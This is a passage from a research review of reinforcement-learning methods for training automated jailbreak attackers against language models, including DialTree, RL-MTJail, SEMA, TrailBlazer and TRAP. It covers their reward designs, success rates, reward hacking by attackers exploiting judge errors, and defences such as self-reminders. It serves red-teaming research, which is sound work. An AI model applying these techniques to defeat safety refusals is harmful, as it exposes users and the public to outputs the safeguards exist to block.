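The setting is also poorly suited to testing long-range planning, because the strategy policy cannot make a myopic target more receptive to a later request. Repeating the ablation with a context-aware target would be a better test of planning. The most useful control would be a single policy that receives the goal and a randomly chosen guide, and trains on the same number of replies from the target.

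### When the guard model is also the judge

In Belaire and colleagues' setup, as in the Dialogue Action Tokens test, the same model judges the replies and supplies the reward. The attacker can therefore raise its success rate by eliciting harmless replies that this model misclassifies as harmful.

Chouldechova and colleagues give the relation between the measured rate and the true rate $\alpha$ for a single try:

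$$\mathbb{E}[\text{measured rate}] = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha),$$

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts. In their example, two targets both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. The measured rates are still 60% and 46%, because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two.

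More turns make a false positive more likely. Suppose, as an invented example, that a guard wrongly flags 2% of harmless replies, independently each time. A safe target would be counted as failing in about 10% of five-turn conversations and 45% of thirty-turn ones. Training could raise these rates if the attacker learns to steer the conversation towards replies that the guard gets wrong.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) suggests that such errors are common. It compared four automatic judges, including a version of Llama Guard, with human labels on replies from four targets, one of them Llama-3.1-8B. On average the judges did only slightly better than chance. This understates their accuracy in everyday use, because people labelled only replies that another automatic judge had already marked as harmful, which leaves out the easy refusals. But much of an attacker's training involves borderline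 replies, where the judges are less reliable. The study also found that attacks which sample many replies benefit disproportionately from false positives.

Two papers give direct evidence that attackers exploit their rewards. *Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution* (2026) reports that training on a guard score alone can produce replies that score well but have drifted from the original request. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes a learned attack that earned a high score through repetition without revealing a real weakness in the defence.

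In one of the sample conversations that Belaire and colleagues publish, the target's last reply is harmful, but not in the way the request asked for. This is an example of the first problem, which can arise because their reward has no term for the goal. A single example can't show how often this happens.

The paper also includes an ablation over guard models, but reports only mean scores. Good results with several guards would show that the method does not depend on any one of them, but the attacker could still be learning each guard's mistakes in turn. Ruling this out requires one guard to supply the reward and an unrelated judge, or a person, to count the successes. *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* uses a separate judge at test time and a human check, and still lists reward hacking as a limitation.

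Other researchers change the reward itself. The co-evolution paper rewards the attacker only if its message stays close enough in meaning to the original request, and checks this before querying the target, which saves queries. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) adds a bonus for preserving the request's intent, and *SEMA* (2026) accounts for drift from the intent and scores only the final reply. A similarity test can hinder a gradual approach, which may need early messages that look unlike the goal.

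### Auditing the reward

In *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming*, Liu, Kemik and colleagues (2026) at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia describe training an attacker against the guardrails of a financial-services system, the filters that screen what goes into and comes out of its model. When they checked the attacker's recorded wins by hand, they found that some were not real, because a filter had been unavailable or had let everything through after an error, or because the judge had counted a correct refusal as a success.

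The attacker can also be wrongly credited in two other ways. In one task, it must include a given piece of personal information, such as a phone number, in a text without a detector noticing. It can get credit without doing this by leaving the number out or changing a digit. In other tasks, the judge may credit the attacker for a real violation of a policy other than the one being tested. Liu and colleagues give the example of an attacker that is supposed to obtain a chocolate-cake recipe but gets somebody's email address instead.

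Some of the fixes are simple. The system counts empty replies and unreadable verdicts as failures for the attacker, then drops them from training. An attack that omits the required information earns no reward. The judge must also link each success to the selected policy, and the system rejects successes that belong to another policy.

The study then tested specialised models that return a decision instead of writing text. A commercial model called Jev checked 800 of the attacker's texts for the required information and reached 97.3% balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on texts with and without that information. The archived verdicts of an earlier language-model checker reached 87.8%. Wrong acceptances, which would let an attacker collect an undeserved reward, fell from 13.5% with the earlier checker to 2.5% with Jev. Claude Opus 4.8, a general model from Anthropic, reached 96.8%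 balanced accuracy but took 3.6 seconds per check, compared with 0.18 seconds for Jev.

The researchers collected 274 cases of possible wrong-policy credit, in which Opus had recorded a success but its explanation suggested a different violation. One author reviewed them and confirmed that Opus was wrong in all 274. Jev rejected 223 of them (81.4%).

Jev seems to pick out false successes rather than reject nearly everything, which would also do well on that test. On ordinary records, it rejected only about a third of the successes that Opus had credited. It may also be discarding real successes, and an attacker would then lose useful rewards. The study can't show whether this happens, because its labels for ordinary records come from Opus.

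A small open model called Laya agreed with Opus on 52.7% of records before training on Opus's verdicts and 92.3% afterwards. The 92.3% is not comparable with Jev's 80.3%. Opus judged about 57% of Jev's test records to be successes, but only about 21% of Laya's (both calculated from the published precision and recall). Laya was also trained on Opus's verdicts, so some of its agreement could come from repeating Opus's mistakes.

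All these tests used saved records. Liu and colleagues did not retrain an attacker with the improved judge, so the judge's effect on what an attacker learns is still unknown. An attacker would also adapt to that judge, and could learn to produce false successes like the 51 that Jev accepted.

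## Late 2025 to early 2026: attackers that plan within a single policy

A two-level attacker must make its utterance policy follow the strategy policy's guide. A single language model that chooses both the approach and the wording avoids this problem, and it isn't limited to a fixed list of approaches. Training it on the results of whole conversations makes it more likely to open with a harmless message that helps a later one succeed, so it could learn strategy without a separate strategy policy. Three papers from October 2025 to February 2026 trained attackers of this kind, and their results are a demanding baseline for any separate strategy policy.

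### One advantage for the whole conversation

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RL-MTJail*, describe the basic way to extend GRPO from single replies to conversations. For each harmful request, the attacker holds a group of $G$ conversations with the target. Conversation $i$ earns one reward, $R_i$, for the harmfulness of the target's last reply. The attacker's message at turn $t$ then gets the advantage

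$$\hat{A}_{i,t} = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}.$$

Nothing on the right depends on $t$, so every turn of a conversation gets the same advantage. Each message then contributes PPO's clipped term,

$$\min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat{A}_{i,t},\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_{i,t}\big),$$

where $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability ratio for the message. Training averages this term over the $T_i$ turns of conversation $i$, then over the $G$ conversations in the group, and maximises the result. A further term keeps the attacker close to its starting point.

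In the earlier example of four tutoring sessions, suppose the tutor in the one successful session asked a useful question, told a joke and drew a diagram. All three messages get +1.73. The joke doesn't deserve this credit, but jokes also occur in failed sessions, where they get −0.58, so their credit tends to average out over many groups. Park and colleagues object that equal credit hides which turn helped.

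The method's strength is that it gives an opening message full credit for a success several turns later. Belaire and colleagues' utterance policy, by contrast, depends on the guide to account for later turns.

### DialTree: reasoning, branching and pruning

*Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* introduced DialTree, also called DialTree-RPO, in October 2025. It combines this kind of training with written reasoning and a search over possible conversations. The attacker is Llama-3.1-8B, which the researchers first fine-tuned on 397 red-teaming conversations so that it would stop refusing and learn the output format. Reinforcement learning then repeats the following steps for each goal:

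1. The attacker reads the goal and the conversation so far, including its own earlier reasoning. It writes several candidates, each made up of some reasoning and a message.
2. The system discards candidates that lack either part or have drifted off the subject.
3. The target answers each remaining message, without access to the goal or the reasoning. A guard model scores the reply, and a success ends that branch.
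4. The other branches continue for up to five turns. If there are too many, the system keeps a random selection.

Each path through the finished tree counts as one conversation, with a reward of 1 if the guard model flagged any reply and 0 otherwise. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big[R(g,\tau)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big),$$

where $g$ is the goal, $\tau$ the conversation and $R$ its reward. The term $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the attacker $\pi$ has moved from the fine-tuned model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving.

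The tree improves credit assignment even though each path still has only one advantage. Suppose a tutor tries two openings, a diagram and a rule, and continues each in two ways. Both sessions that open with the diagram end in a pass, but only one of those that open with the rule does. Each pass then gets an advantage of +0.58 and the failure gets −1.73, so the diagram's total is +1.15 and the rule's is −1.15. An opening's credit therefore reflects several continuations, whereas in separate conversations it would depend on just one.

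Branching can also reduce the number of queries to the target. With two candidates per turn, a full tree of five turns contains 32 conversations but needs 62 attacker messages, compared with 160 for 32 separate conversations. The main experiment used four candidates and kept up to 32 branches per turn, so it could require as many as 340 messages.

Equal credit caused one serious failure. The attacker uses fixed markers to separate its reasoning from its message. About 60% of early training conversations had negative advantages, and training penalised every token in them, including the markers. As a result, the attacker stopped following the format reliably, and within 40 training steps nearly all its conversations contained a malformed turn. Leaving the markers out of the update whenever the advantage was negative kept the share of malformed conversations below 50% for most of training.

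### What training and search each contributed

The researchers tested DialTree on 200 HarmBench requests, with one conversation of up to five turns per request. GPT-4o judged the replies, and only its highest harm score counted as a success. DialTree succeeded on an average of 81.5% of requests across 12 target models, compared with about 37% for X-Teaming, the best earlier method. Its success rate was 86% against GPT-4o and 71% against Claude 4 Sonnet, where no earlier method exceeded 26%. DialTree had trained against only a one-billion-parameter Llama model, so the results also show that its approach transfers to much larger targets.

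Ten of the targets appear in enough comparisons to separate the main components. These averages are calculated from the published rates for each target.

| Attacker | Average success |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned only | 43.9% |
| Trained with GRPO on separate conversations | 68.8% |
| Trained with GRPO on trees, two candidates per turn | 77.3% |
| Full version, with four candidates and more training goals | 85.3% |

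Ordinary multi-turn training added about 25 points, and adding tree search during training contributed another 8.5. The researchers switched tree search off for testing, so that gain comes from what the attacker learned. The final row changes both the number of candidates and the number of goals, so it doesn't separate their effects.

The estimate for the tree is less certain than the one for training. Across five training runs of the full method, the success rate had a standard deviation of 6 points on GPT-4o and 11 on Grok-4. Training was also sensitive to its settings. With two candidates per turn, increasing the number of goals from 200 to 500 lowered success against GPT-4o from 77.5% to 51%.

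Pruning mattered more than branching in DialTree's results. On three open targets, the tree averaged 76.2% with pruning and 51.2% without it, while separate conversations with the same pruning rules but no branching averaged 66.3%. DialTree learns without a list of strategies, but it relies on its designers' definition of an off-topic message.

Part of the tree's benefit may come from exploration. A measure of word overlap between training conversations fell from 0.55 without branching to 0.16 with four candidates, so the attacker was trying more varied messages. Nachum and colleagues found that most of the benefit of hierarchy in their robot tasks came from exploration, and DialTree seems to get some of the same benefit without a second policy. DialTree's ablations don't test the written reasoning, because every version includes it.

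### RL-MTJail: rewards for individual turns

*RL-MTJail*, from December 2025, describes the method that later papers call TROJail. *TROJail* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the version published in the proceedings of ACL, a computational linguistics conference. The two versions share most of their authors and describe the same two turn-level rewards.

These rewards supplement the sparse reward at the end of the conversation. The refusal reward is 0 if the target refuses and otherwise equals the harm score of its reply. The progress reward is

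$$\frac{t}{T}\,\mathrm{sim}(x_0,y_t),$$

where $x_0$ is the original request, $y_t$ the reply at turn $t$, and $\mathrm{sim}$ the similarity of their embeddings. If the similarity is 0.5, the reward is 0.1 on the first of five turns and 0.5 on the last. The attacker can therefore start far from the subject at little cost, as long as it gets closer later.

Let $h_{i,t}$ be the sum of the two rewards after subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The advantage becomes

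$$\hat{A}_{i,t} = \hat{A}_i + \lambda \sum_{s=t}^{T_i} \gamma^{\,s-t} h_{i,s},$$

where $\hat{A}_i$ is the advantage from the final result and $\lambda$ is the weight on the turn rewards. Different turns can now get different credit, and an early message still benefits from later progress.

Xiong and colleagues based the refusal reward on an experiment in which they inserted messages of varying harmfulness into 50 existing conversations and replayed them. The average harm of the conversation rose with the harm of the reply to the inserted message, but fell sharply if the target refused that message. This is better evidence than a correlation because the researchers controlled the inserted messages. The evidence for the progress reward is weaker. Replies in successful conversations moved closer to the request, but a reply that fulfils a request will resemble it anyway.

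The refusal reward also has a drawback for gradual attacks, because a harmless answer to a useful opening question scores close to 0, the same as a refusal. The opening can earn credit only through its similarity to the request, the rewards from later turns and the final result.

The attacker was a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters. Xiong and colleagues allowed five turns and three attempts per request, and counted a success when the HarmBench classifier gave a harm score above 0.9. Averaged over four targets and three sets of requests, the attacker with turn rewards succeeded on 86.2% of requests. Rewarding only the final result gave 81.4%, and X-Teaming, again the best earlier method, reached 73.1%. Most of the improvement over X-Teaming therefore came from training on whole conversations.

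The benefit of the turn rewards varied widely by target. These figures average the three sets of requests.

| Target | Final result only | With turn rewards | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 65.4% | 77.8% | 12.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 89.0% | 94.3% | 5.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.2% | 80.6% | 1.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.1% | 92.3% | 0.2 |

The detailed ablation used Gemma, the target with the largest gain. The refusal reward alone reached 75.5%, and the progress reward alone reached 70.4%. The turn rewards hardly helped on Llama, which was also fairly resistant, so they don't always help against resistant targets.

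Xiong and colleagues also found that successful attacks took more turns on harder requests, and they interpret this as adaptation. But a conversation ends as soon as the attack succeeds, so harder requests would take more turns even if the attacker didn't adapt.

### SEMA: writing the script in advance

An adaptive attacker has to learn how to respond to many possible replies. *SEMA*, from February 2026, avoids this by writing every message before the conversation begins:

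$$(x_1,\dots,x_T) \sim \pi(\cdot \mid g).$$

The system sends the messages in order, regardless of the target's replies. The target still has the whole conversation in its context, so early messages can prepare for later ones. But for the attacker, the script is one long action followed by one reward. This makes the problem a contextual bandit, as it was for Perez and colleagues, and GRPO applies in its original form.

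During training, a language model reads the target's last reply and gives three scores from 0 to 1. The reward combines them as

$$R = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{alignment} \times (\text{risk} + \text{detail}),$$

where alignment measures whether the reply answers the original request. Because alignment multiplies the other scores, a harmful reply on the wrong subject earns little. With invented scores of 0.9 for risk and 0.7 for detail, the reward is 0.72 if alignment is 0.9 and 0.08 if it is 0.1.

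Removing alignment from the reward lowered average success from 67.5% to 50.4% on AdvBench requests. When the researchers rewarded the attacker only for avoiding refusals, it learned to ask harmless questions. The target never refused, but the language-model judge rated none of the attacks successful.

SEMA succeeded on 70.6% of HarmBench requests against Llama-3.1-8B and 79.8% against GPT-4.1-mini, with one script per request and the HarmBench classifier as judge. Its results on AdvBench were slightly higher on average, but 80% of those requests were also in its training set.

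The comparison with adaptive attacks is fairest on GPT-4.1-mini, because most of the adaptive baselines wrote their messages in conversations with that model. When the researchers tested those messages on another target, the baselines couldn't respond to its replies. On GPT-4.1-mini, Crescendo reached 47.8%, well below SEMA.

SEMA's lead was much less clear on GPT-oss-20B, an open OpenAI model that resisted most attacks. The HarmBench classifier put SEMA's success rate at 39.0% and Crescendo's at 35.2%, while a stricter language-model judge put both at 15.1%.

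These results suggest that much of the benefit of a multi-turn attack doesn't depend on reacting to replies. Park and colleagues also list nearly equal averages for SEMA (86.58%) and TROJail (86.23%). But the TROJail figure matches the average in the TROJail paper to two decimal places, so they may have copied it rather than run the method again. However, a fixed script can't change course after a refusal.

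In tests with a 3-billion-parameter attacker, success rose as training allowed more turns per script, peaked at seven, and fell at ten. The researchers suspect that the small model couldn't write good ten-turn scripts. The total length of the scripts rose and fell in the same way, so the number of turns may not be the only cause.

### Is reasoning a strategy policy in disguise?

DialTree's attacker writes its reasoning $c_t$ before its message $x_t$, so the probability of the two together is

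$$\pi(c_t,x_t\mid s_t)=\pi(c_t\mid s_t)\,\pi(x_t\mid s_t,c_t).$$

DialTree looks like Belaire and colleagues' design, with reasoning in place of the guide. Both the reasoning and the guide are readable, and each lasts for a single message. DialTree keeps its earlier reasoning in the state, whereas their strategy policy has no record of its past guides.

The equation doesn't establish a hierarchy, because any text can be split this way, such as an email into its first sentence and the rest. The reasoning works as a strategy only if changing it changes what the attacker does. Researchers could test this by replacing the reasoning with reasoning from another conversation about the same goal, then checking whether the next message follows the substitute. If the message stayed much the same, that would suggest the reasoning has little effect on what the attacker writes.

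RL-MTJail provides a little evidence that explicit reasoning isn't essential, since its attacker generates each message directly from the conversation. But it differs from DialTree in too many other ways to show how much DialTree's reasoning adds.

DialTree may act hierarchically, with its reasoning controlling the message, but it learns at only one level. The same weights produce the reasoning and the message, and both get the same advantage. ArCHer has the opposite arrangement, with a single level of action but a separate critic for whole utterances.

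### What a matched comparison would require

At first sight, the single policies appear to do better in the published results. All four attackers in this table were tested on Llama-3.1-8B using HarmBench requests, with the conversation history available.

| Attacker | Judge | Budget per request | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL-MTJail | HarmBench classifier, score above 0.9 | Three attempts of up to five turns | 84.5% |
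| DialTree | GPT-4o, highest score only | One attempt of up to five turns | 81.5% |
| SEMA | HarmBench classifier | One script | 70.6% |
| Two-level attacker | Llama Guard | One attempt of up to five turns | 62.5% |

This ranking is weak evidence about the effect of hierarchy, because the judges, budgets, and attackers' starting models, rewards and training data all differ. Belaire and colleagues' ablation showed a benefit from training the strategy level, but its single-level version had no reasoning step.

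A better experiment could start with two copies of DialTree's fine-tuned attacker, one to write the reasoning and the other to write the message. Both would still receive the goal and the same advantage for the conversation. Comparing this pair with the original would test whether separate weights help. Hiding the goal from the message writer, or giving each copy its own critic, would be a separate test.

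The pair and the single model would need the same reward, pruning rules and number of target replies during training. Total computation is harder to match, because the pair has twice as many weights but each of its models writes only part of the text. A larger single model would also be a useful control. The final judge should be independent of the reward.

Repeated training runs would matter as much as the design. If results varied by a standard deviation of 6 points, as DialTree's did on GPT-4o, five runs of each version would give a standard error of about 3.8 points on the difference between them, so a real five-point advantage for either version could easily go unnoticed.

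## February to October 2026: choosing strategies with a memory of past attempts

DialTree, RL-MTJail and SEMA train the language model that writes the attack. Two other systems from 2026, TrailBlazer and TRAP, leave the writing to models they don't train and learn only which approach to try next. This makes the strategy level easier to study separately.

### TrailBlazer's record of earlier attempts

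Yoon, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *TrailBlazer*, started from RLbreaker, in which a small network repeatedly picks one of five mutators and a helper model rewrites the prompt. They kept the mutators and the reward but changed what the network reads. RLbreaker's network reads only $\phi(p_t)$, the embedding of the current prompt. TrailBlazer adds a record of each earlier step:

$$h_{t-i} = \big(\phi(p_{t-i}),\ y_{t-i},\ r_{t-i},\ a_{t-i}\big).$$

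Here $p$ is the prompt at that step, $y$ a set of four features of the reply, $r$ the reward and $a$ the mutator chosen. The simpler version of TrailBlazer puts the last $K$ records after the current prompt:

$$s_t = \big[\phi(p_t)\,\|\,h_{t-1}\,\|\cdots\|\,h_{t-K}\big].$$

An embedding contains 1,024 numbers and a record 1,030, so with $K=5$ the network reads 6,174 numbers. The full version uses attention to compress the records into one. Let $H_t$ be the matrix of the $K$ records, $d$ the length of a record, and $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ matrices that training adjusts. Then

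$$\alpha_t = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{(W_Q\,\phi(p_t))(W_K H_t)^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad \tilde h_t = \alpha_t W_V H_t, \qquad s_t = \big[\phi(p_t)\,\|\,\tilde h_t\big].$$

The first formula scores how well each record matches the current prompt, and the softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. For example, if a tutor is revising a worksheet after three failed versions and the weights are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 (invented numbers), the summary $\tilde h_t$ mostly reflects the first version.

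RLbreaker's network does not take the target's reply as input. TrailBlazer's latest record fills this gap, but it describes the reply only crudely. The refusal feature checks for keywords, and the toxicity feature checks for five listed words. The feature called perplexity is a token count, so it largely repeats the length feature. The reward is probably more informative, but it depends on a reference answer. If the records contain the same reward at test time, the attacker needs a reference answer for every new request, whereas RLbreaker's network does not need one.

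Yoon and colleagues use "HRL" in the paper to mean history-augmented reinforcement learning, although it usually stands for hierarchical reinforcement learning. They also write about conversational turns, but the steps are successive rewrites of one prompt. The attacker keeps a history, while the target receives each version without the earlier ones. TrailBlazer does have two levels, because the network chooses an edit and the helper model carries it out, but only the network learns.

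### How much the memory helped

Yoon and colleagues trained the network on 364 AdvBench requests and tested it on the other 156, with up to 50 prompts per request. GPT-4o scored the replies, and only the top score counted as a success.

| Target | RLbreaker | With history | With history and attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-11B | 37.18% | 60.25% | 95.51% |
| GPT-oss-20B | 4.48% | 74.84% | 85.30% |

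RLbreaker already did well on two easier targets, so success rose only from 89.74% to 96.79% on Qwen3-14B and from 98.71% to 100% on Gemma 3-12B. Success also rose on HarmBench requests without retraining, from 50.31% to 91.19% on Llama and from 5.03% to 54.09% on GPT-oss-20B.

Memory may not account for all of these large differences. RLbreaker trains without a critic, whereas Yoon and colleagues describe one that estimates the value of each state, so better advantage estimates could explain part of the first increase. The Llama baseline may also reflect an unlucky training run. A copy of RLbreaker trained against Qwen3-14B succeeded on 53.20% of requests against Llama, compared with 37.18% for the copy trained against Llama itself.

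The effect of history length on Llama was uneven.

| Records kept ($K$) | Success | Prompts per successful request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.38% | 17.9 |
| 2 | 85.26% | 17.3 |
| 3 | 83.33% | 10.5 |
| 4 | 89.74% | 17.9 |
| 5 | 95.51% | 6.3 |

With one record, attention cannot weight some records over others, because the single weight must equal 1. Yet this version did slightly better than the simpler one with five records, which reached 60.25%. Thousands of extra inputs may have been too many for the small network, in which case attention helps partly by making the record shorter.

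The gain from four records to five is puzzling because each training attempt lasts at most five steps, so the fifth choice has only four earlier steps to draw on. Unless the record carries over when the system switches to a new starting prompt, the fifth slot should add little, and the difference of nine requests could then come from variation between training runs. Yoon and colleagues used five records for Llama because it performed better, and four for the other targets. They appear to have made this choice using the test requests, so 95.51% is probably somewhat too high.

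The judge affected the results as well. When Gemini 2.5 Flash rescored the replies, TrailBlazer's success rate fell to 62.17% on Llama, 58.33% on Qwen3-14B and 21.79% on GPT-oss-20B. It still beat RLbreaker on all three, but by only six points on Qwen3-14B.

### New targets and defences

TrailBlazer's results show little sign that memory helps it adapt to GPT-oss-20B after training against another model, even though each reply provides information about the new target. After training against Llama, it succeeded on two of 156 requests (1.28%), the same as RLbreaker. After training against Qwen3-14B, it succeeded on 5.13%. Transfer worked much better in the other direction, with 93.59% success on Llama after training against GPT-oss-20B. The network seems to learn how to respond to the kinds of history it met in training, and those responses may be of little use against a new target that refuses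 nearly everything.

The next table gives TrailBlazer's success rates against three defences. The perplexity filter rejects prompts to which a small language model assigns low probability. Rephrasing has the target reword the prompt before answering, and the self-reminder adds text reminding the target to behave responsibly.

| Target | No defence | Perplexity filter | Rephrasing | Self-reminder |
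|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-11B | 95.51% | 60.31% | 98.08% | 83.97% |
| GPT-oss-20B | 85.30% | 70.51% | 65.38% | 31.76% |
| Qwen3-14B | 96.79% | 96.80% | 96.15% | 27.56% |
| Gemma 3-12B | 100% | 96.80% | 97.44% | 40.38% |

The self-reminder takes little compute and had the largest effect on three of the four targets. It also removed most of the benefit of memory on Qwen3-14B and Gemma, where RLbreaker scored within two points of TrailBlazer.

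Rephrasing prompts as a defence made attacks on Llama more successful. TrailBlazer's success rate rose by less than three percentage points, but RLbreaker's rose from 37.18% to 91.03%. Yoon and colleagues suggest that rewording removes surface features that would otherwise trigger a refusal. If so, RLbreaker had struggled with Llama largely because of how its prompts were worded. The target reworded and answered each prompt in a single call, so the result might differ if a separate model did the rewording first.

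### TRAP: learning preferences on a tree

TrailBlazer's record covers only a few steps. *TRAP* (Mirbagheri and Sadeghzadeh, October 2026) described an attacker that carries what it learns from one request to the next. It chooses from 164 strategies, which are the leaves of a tree and are grouped into 11 broad families such as role-play, social engineering and obfuscation. Language models helped sort published attacks into the tree, which the researchers checked and fixed before testing.

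To choose a strategy, TRAP starts at the root and picks one branch at a time until it reaches a leaf. Each node $n$ stores a preference $H_n(a)$ for every branch $a$, and a softmax turns the preferences into probabilities:

$$\pi_n(a) = \frac{e^{H_n(a)}}{\sum_b e^{H_n(b)}}.$$

This is a gradient bandit, a learner that adjusts its preferences directly instead of estimating each option's success rate. TRAP also makes some choices at random so that it keeps exploring. After the target replies, each node on the path updates its preferences. If $R$ is the reward credited to that node, $b_n$ the average reward it expects and $\eta$ the step size, the chosen branch $a$ and every other branch $a'$ change by

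$$\Delta H_n(a) = \eta\,(R-b_n)\big(1-\pi_n(a)\big), \qquad \Delta H_n(a') = -\eta\,(R-b_n)\,\pi_n(a').$$

Suppose a tutor has two equally likely branches, pictures and words, and a picture earns 1 more than expected. With $\eta = 0.1$, the preference for pictures rises by 0.05 and the preference for words falls by the same amount, which raises the probability of choosing pictures next time from 50% to 52.5%.

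The choice of leaf gets the full reward, and each decision above it gets 85% of what the decision below it gets. In a path of four decisions, the choice of family gets about 61%. This discount applies per level of the tree, rather than per time step like the $\gamma$ of a Markov decision process. Because the family also gets credit, success with one strategy makes the bandit more likely to choose related ones. The bandit then needs fewer attempts if related strategies work on the same targets, but it can be misled if they merely look alike.

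A separate module writes the prompt by filling in a template for the chosen strategy, often using wording from a stored attack that succeeded. Sometimes another language model drafts or improves the text. The bandit receives only the resulting reward, not the request or the target's reply.

### Does the tree help?

TRAP could send up to ten prompts for each of the 520 AdvBench requests. Across six targets, its success rate ranged from 45.6% on GPT-4o-mini to 97.9% on DeepSeek-V3.2, and it beat the four other methods tested on each. On another target, GPT-OSS-120B, none of the five methods succeeded on any request.

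The rival methods kept their own query budgets, and TRAP started with a store of successful attacks, some of them produced by other methods. TRAP also used the same evaluator for its reward and for counting successes. This evaluator can lower the score of a readable, substantive reply if the prompt used reversed text, which penalises the rival method FlipAttack. FlipAttack scored at most 1.0% here, but between 51.92% and 100% in Yoon and colleagues' tests, which used other targets and allowed up to 50 tries. When Mirbagheri and Sadeghzadeh rescored saved replies with nine judging procedures, no method came first under all of them.

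The ablation is more informative about hierarchy. It used 52 requests per target. The totals below are calculated from the published rates and combine the six targets on which attacks succeeded.

| Version | Strategies | Requests fulfilled, out of 312 |
|---|---|---|
| Full tree, with stored examples | 164 | 261 |
| Smaller tree, with stored examples | 36 | 247 |
| Flat menu, with stored examples | 36 | 241 |
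| Full tree, without stored examples | 164 | 234 |
| Stored examples, without a tree | None | 198 |

The second and third rows directly test the tree, because both versions have the same 36 strategies. With the tree, targets fulfilled six more of the 312 requests, a gain of about two percentage points, and four of those six came from a single target. In a separate test, repeating TRAP with different random seeds on GPT-4o-mini changed its success rate by up to ten points, so a two-point difference could easily be due to chance.

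None of these versions chooses strategies at random, so it is unclear how much of TRAP's gain comes from learning preferences and how much from trying up to ten varied prompts with borrowed wording. Chen and colleagues included a random chooser in RLbreaker's ablation, and their trained network clearly beat it.

### What a bandit gives up

The advantage of a bandit is that it learns from few queries. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (Shukla, Ritik and colleagues, 2026) uses one to choose among 70 known jailbreaks. Trying every jailbreak on each of the 9,036 training requests would take more than 630,000 queries per target, while the bandit needs only one query per request. The best bandit attacks averaged 97% success over 15 open-weight models, as judged by a language model.

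The theory behind these methods limits regret, which here is the gap in success rate between the best single jailbreak and the bandit. For suitable algorithms, this gap shrinks towards zero as the number of requests grows. But matching the best single jailbreak may still leave many failures. Suppose one jailbreak works on 60% of requests and another works only on the remaining 40%. A bandit that can't tell the requests apart will settle near 60%, whereas one that could would reach 100%. A contextual bandit could tell them apart, and Shukla and colleagues tested versions that take an embedding of the request as input. TRAP's bandit doesn't use the request, so it relies on repeated tries.

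Even a contextual bandit doesn't account for how its choice affects later steps, so it would not learn to ask a question whose benefit appears only in the pupil's next answer. This matters little for TRAP, since its target keeps no memory of earlier prompts and one attempt can't prepare it for another. It matters more for an attacker like TrailBlazer, because each rewrite becomes the starting point for the next. PPO can credit an edit for a benefit that appears two steps later. The limitation should matter most in a dialogue, where a choice also changes the target's context. RedTWIZ's bandit avoids the problem by making one choice for a whole conversation, which makes it less flexible.

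*Automated Red Teaming using Reinforcement Learning*, a Stanford course report by Villalta, Lopez and Correa, tested a TrailBlazer-style strategy chooser in real dialogues of up to five turns. The chooser succeeded in 60.0% of 30 conversations, against 43.3% for random choices. Without history, a retrained chooser and random choices both succeeded in 46.7%. The sample is very small, and removing the history also hid the earlier conversation from the target and the prompt-rewriting model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the chooser's memory.

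The training records give another reason for doubt. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its choices, and its maximum for five options is $\ln 5 \approx 1.61$. In further training that started from the successful policy, entropy stayed near 1.60. The policy was therefore choosing among the five edits almost at random, which the researchers interpreted as healthy exploration. Any real advantage over random choices may have come from the attention weights, which the system also passed to the model that rewrote the prompts.

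### Fixed menus and free-text guides

TrailBlazer and TRAP choose from fixed menus, as does one version of Belaire and colleagues' attacker, while the other version writes its guides freely. A short menu is the easiest to learn from. In *A Systematic Investigation of RL-Jailbreaking in LLMs*, Mohammedalamen, Roice and colleagues (2026) expanded RLbreaker's menu from five mutators to ten. Attackers trained with the larger menu did consistently worse after the same amount of training, even though it contained all the original options. The comparison used five training runs per setting, which makes it more convincing than most in this area.

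TRAP's results show that a larger set of strategies can still be worthwhile. The target models fulfilled 14 more requests with the full tree than with the smaller one, 11 of them on GPT-4o-mini. The strategies come with templates and stored examples, so the bandit has less to learn than a network that has to find useful sequences of edits. The two trees also differ in structure, so the number of strategies may not explain the whole gain.

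Free-text guides can cover approaches outside a fixed list. Belaire and colleagues measured variety as the average distance between the embeddings of the attacker's messages, which was 0.92 with free-text guides and 0.85 with the ten fixed ones. The difference is modest, and it shows variety in the text, not in the weaknesses found, because two messages with very different wording can exploit the same flaw. The fixed guides produced more predictable text, with an average perplexity of 7.2, compared with 13.3 for the free-text guides.

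For a developer who wants to fix a model, the main advantage of a menu is that its options can be counted. TRAP's obfuscation family ranked first of eight on DeepSeek-V3.2 and last on Gemini-2.5-Flash, which suggests different priorities for the two developers. *Red-Bandit* (2025), which chooses among models trained in different attack styles, proposes using its choices in the same way, to diagnose each target's weaknesses. RLbreaker's and TrailBlazer's menus are less useful for this, because learning that "shorten" worked doesn't tell a developer what kind of request got through. Written guides can be more specific, but someone has to group similar ones before counting them.

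Even when the strategy label is clear, TRAP can credit the wrong part of an attack. It records the chosen strategy, but the prompt may also contain wording from a stored example that used a different one. If that wording caused the success, the bandit still raises its preference for the chosen strategy, which also distorts the ranking of families. Running each strategy with several different stored examples, and with none, would show how much of its success is due to the strategy itself.

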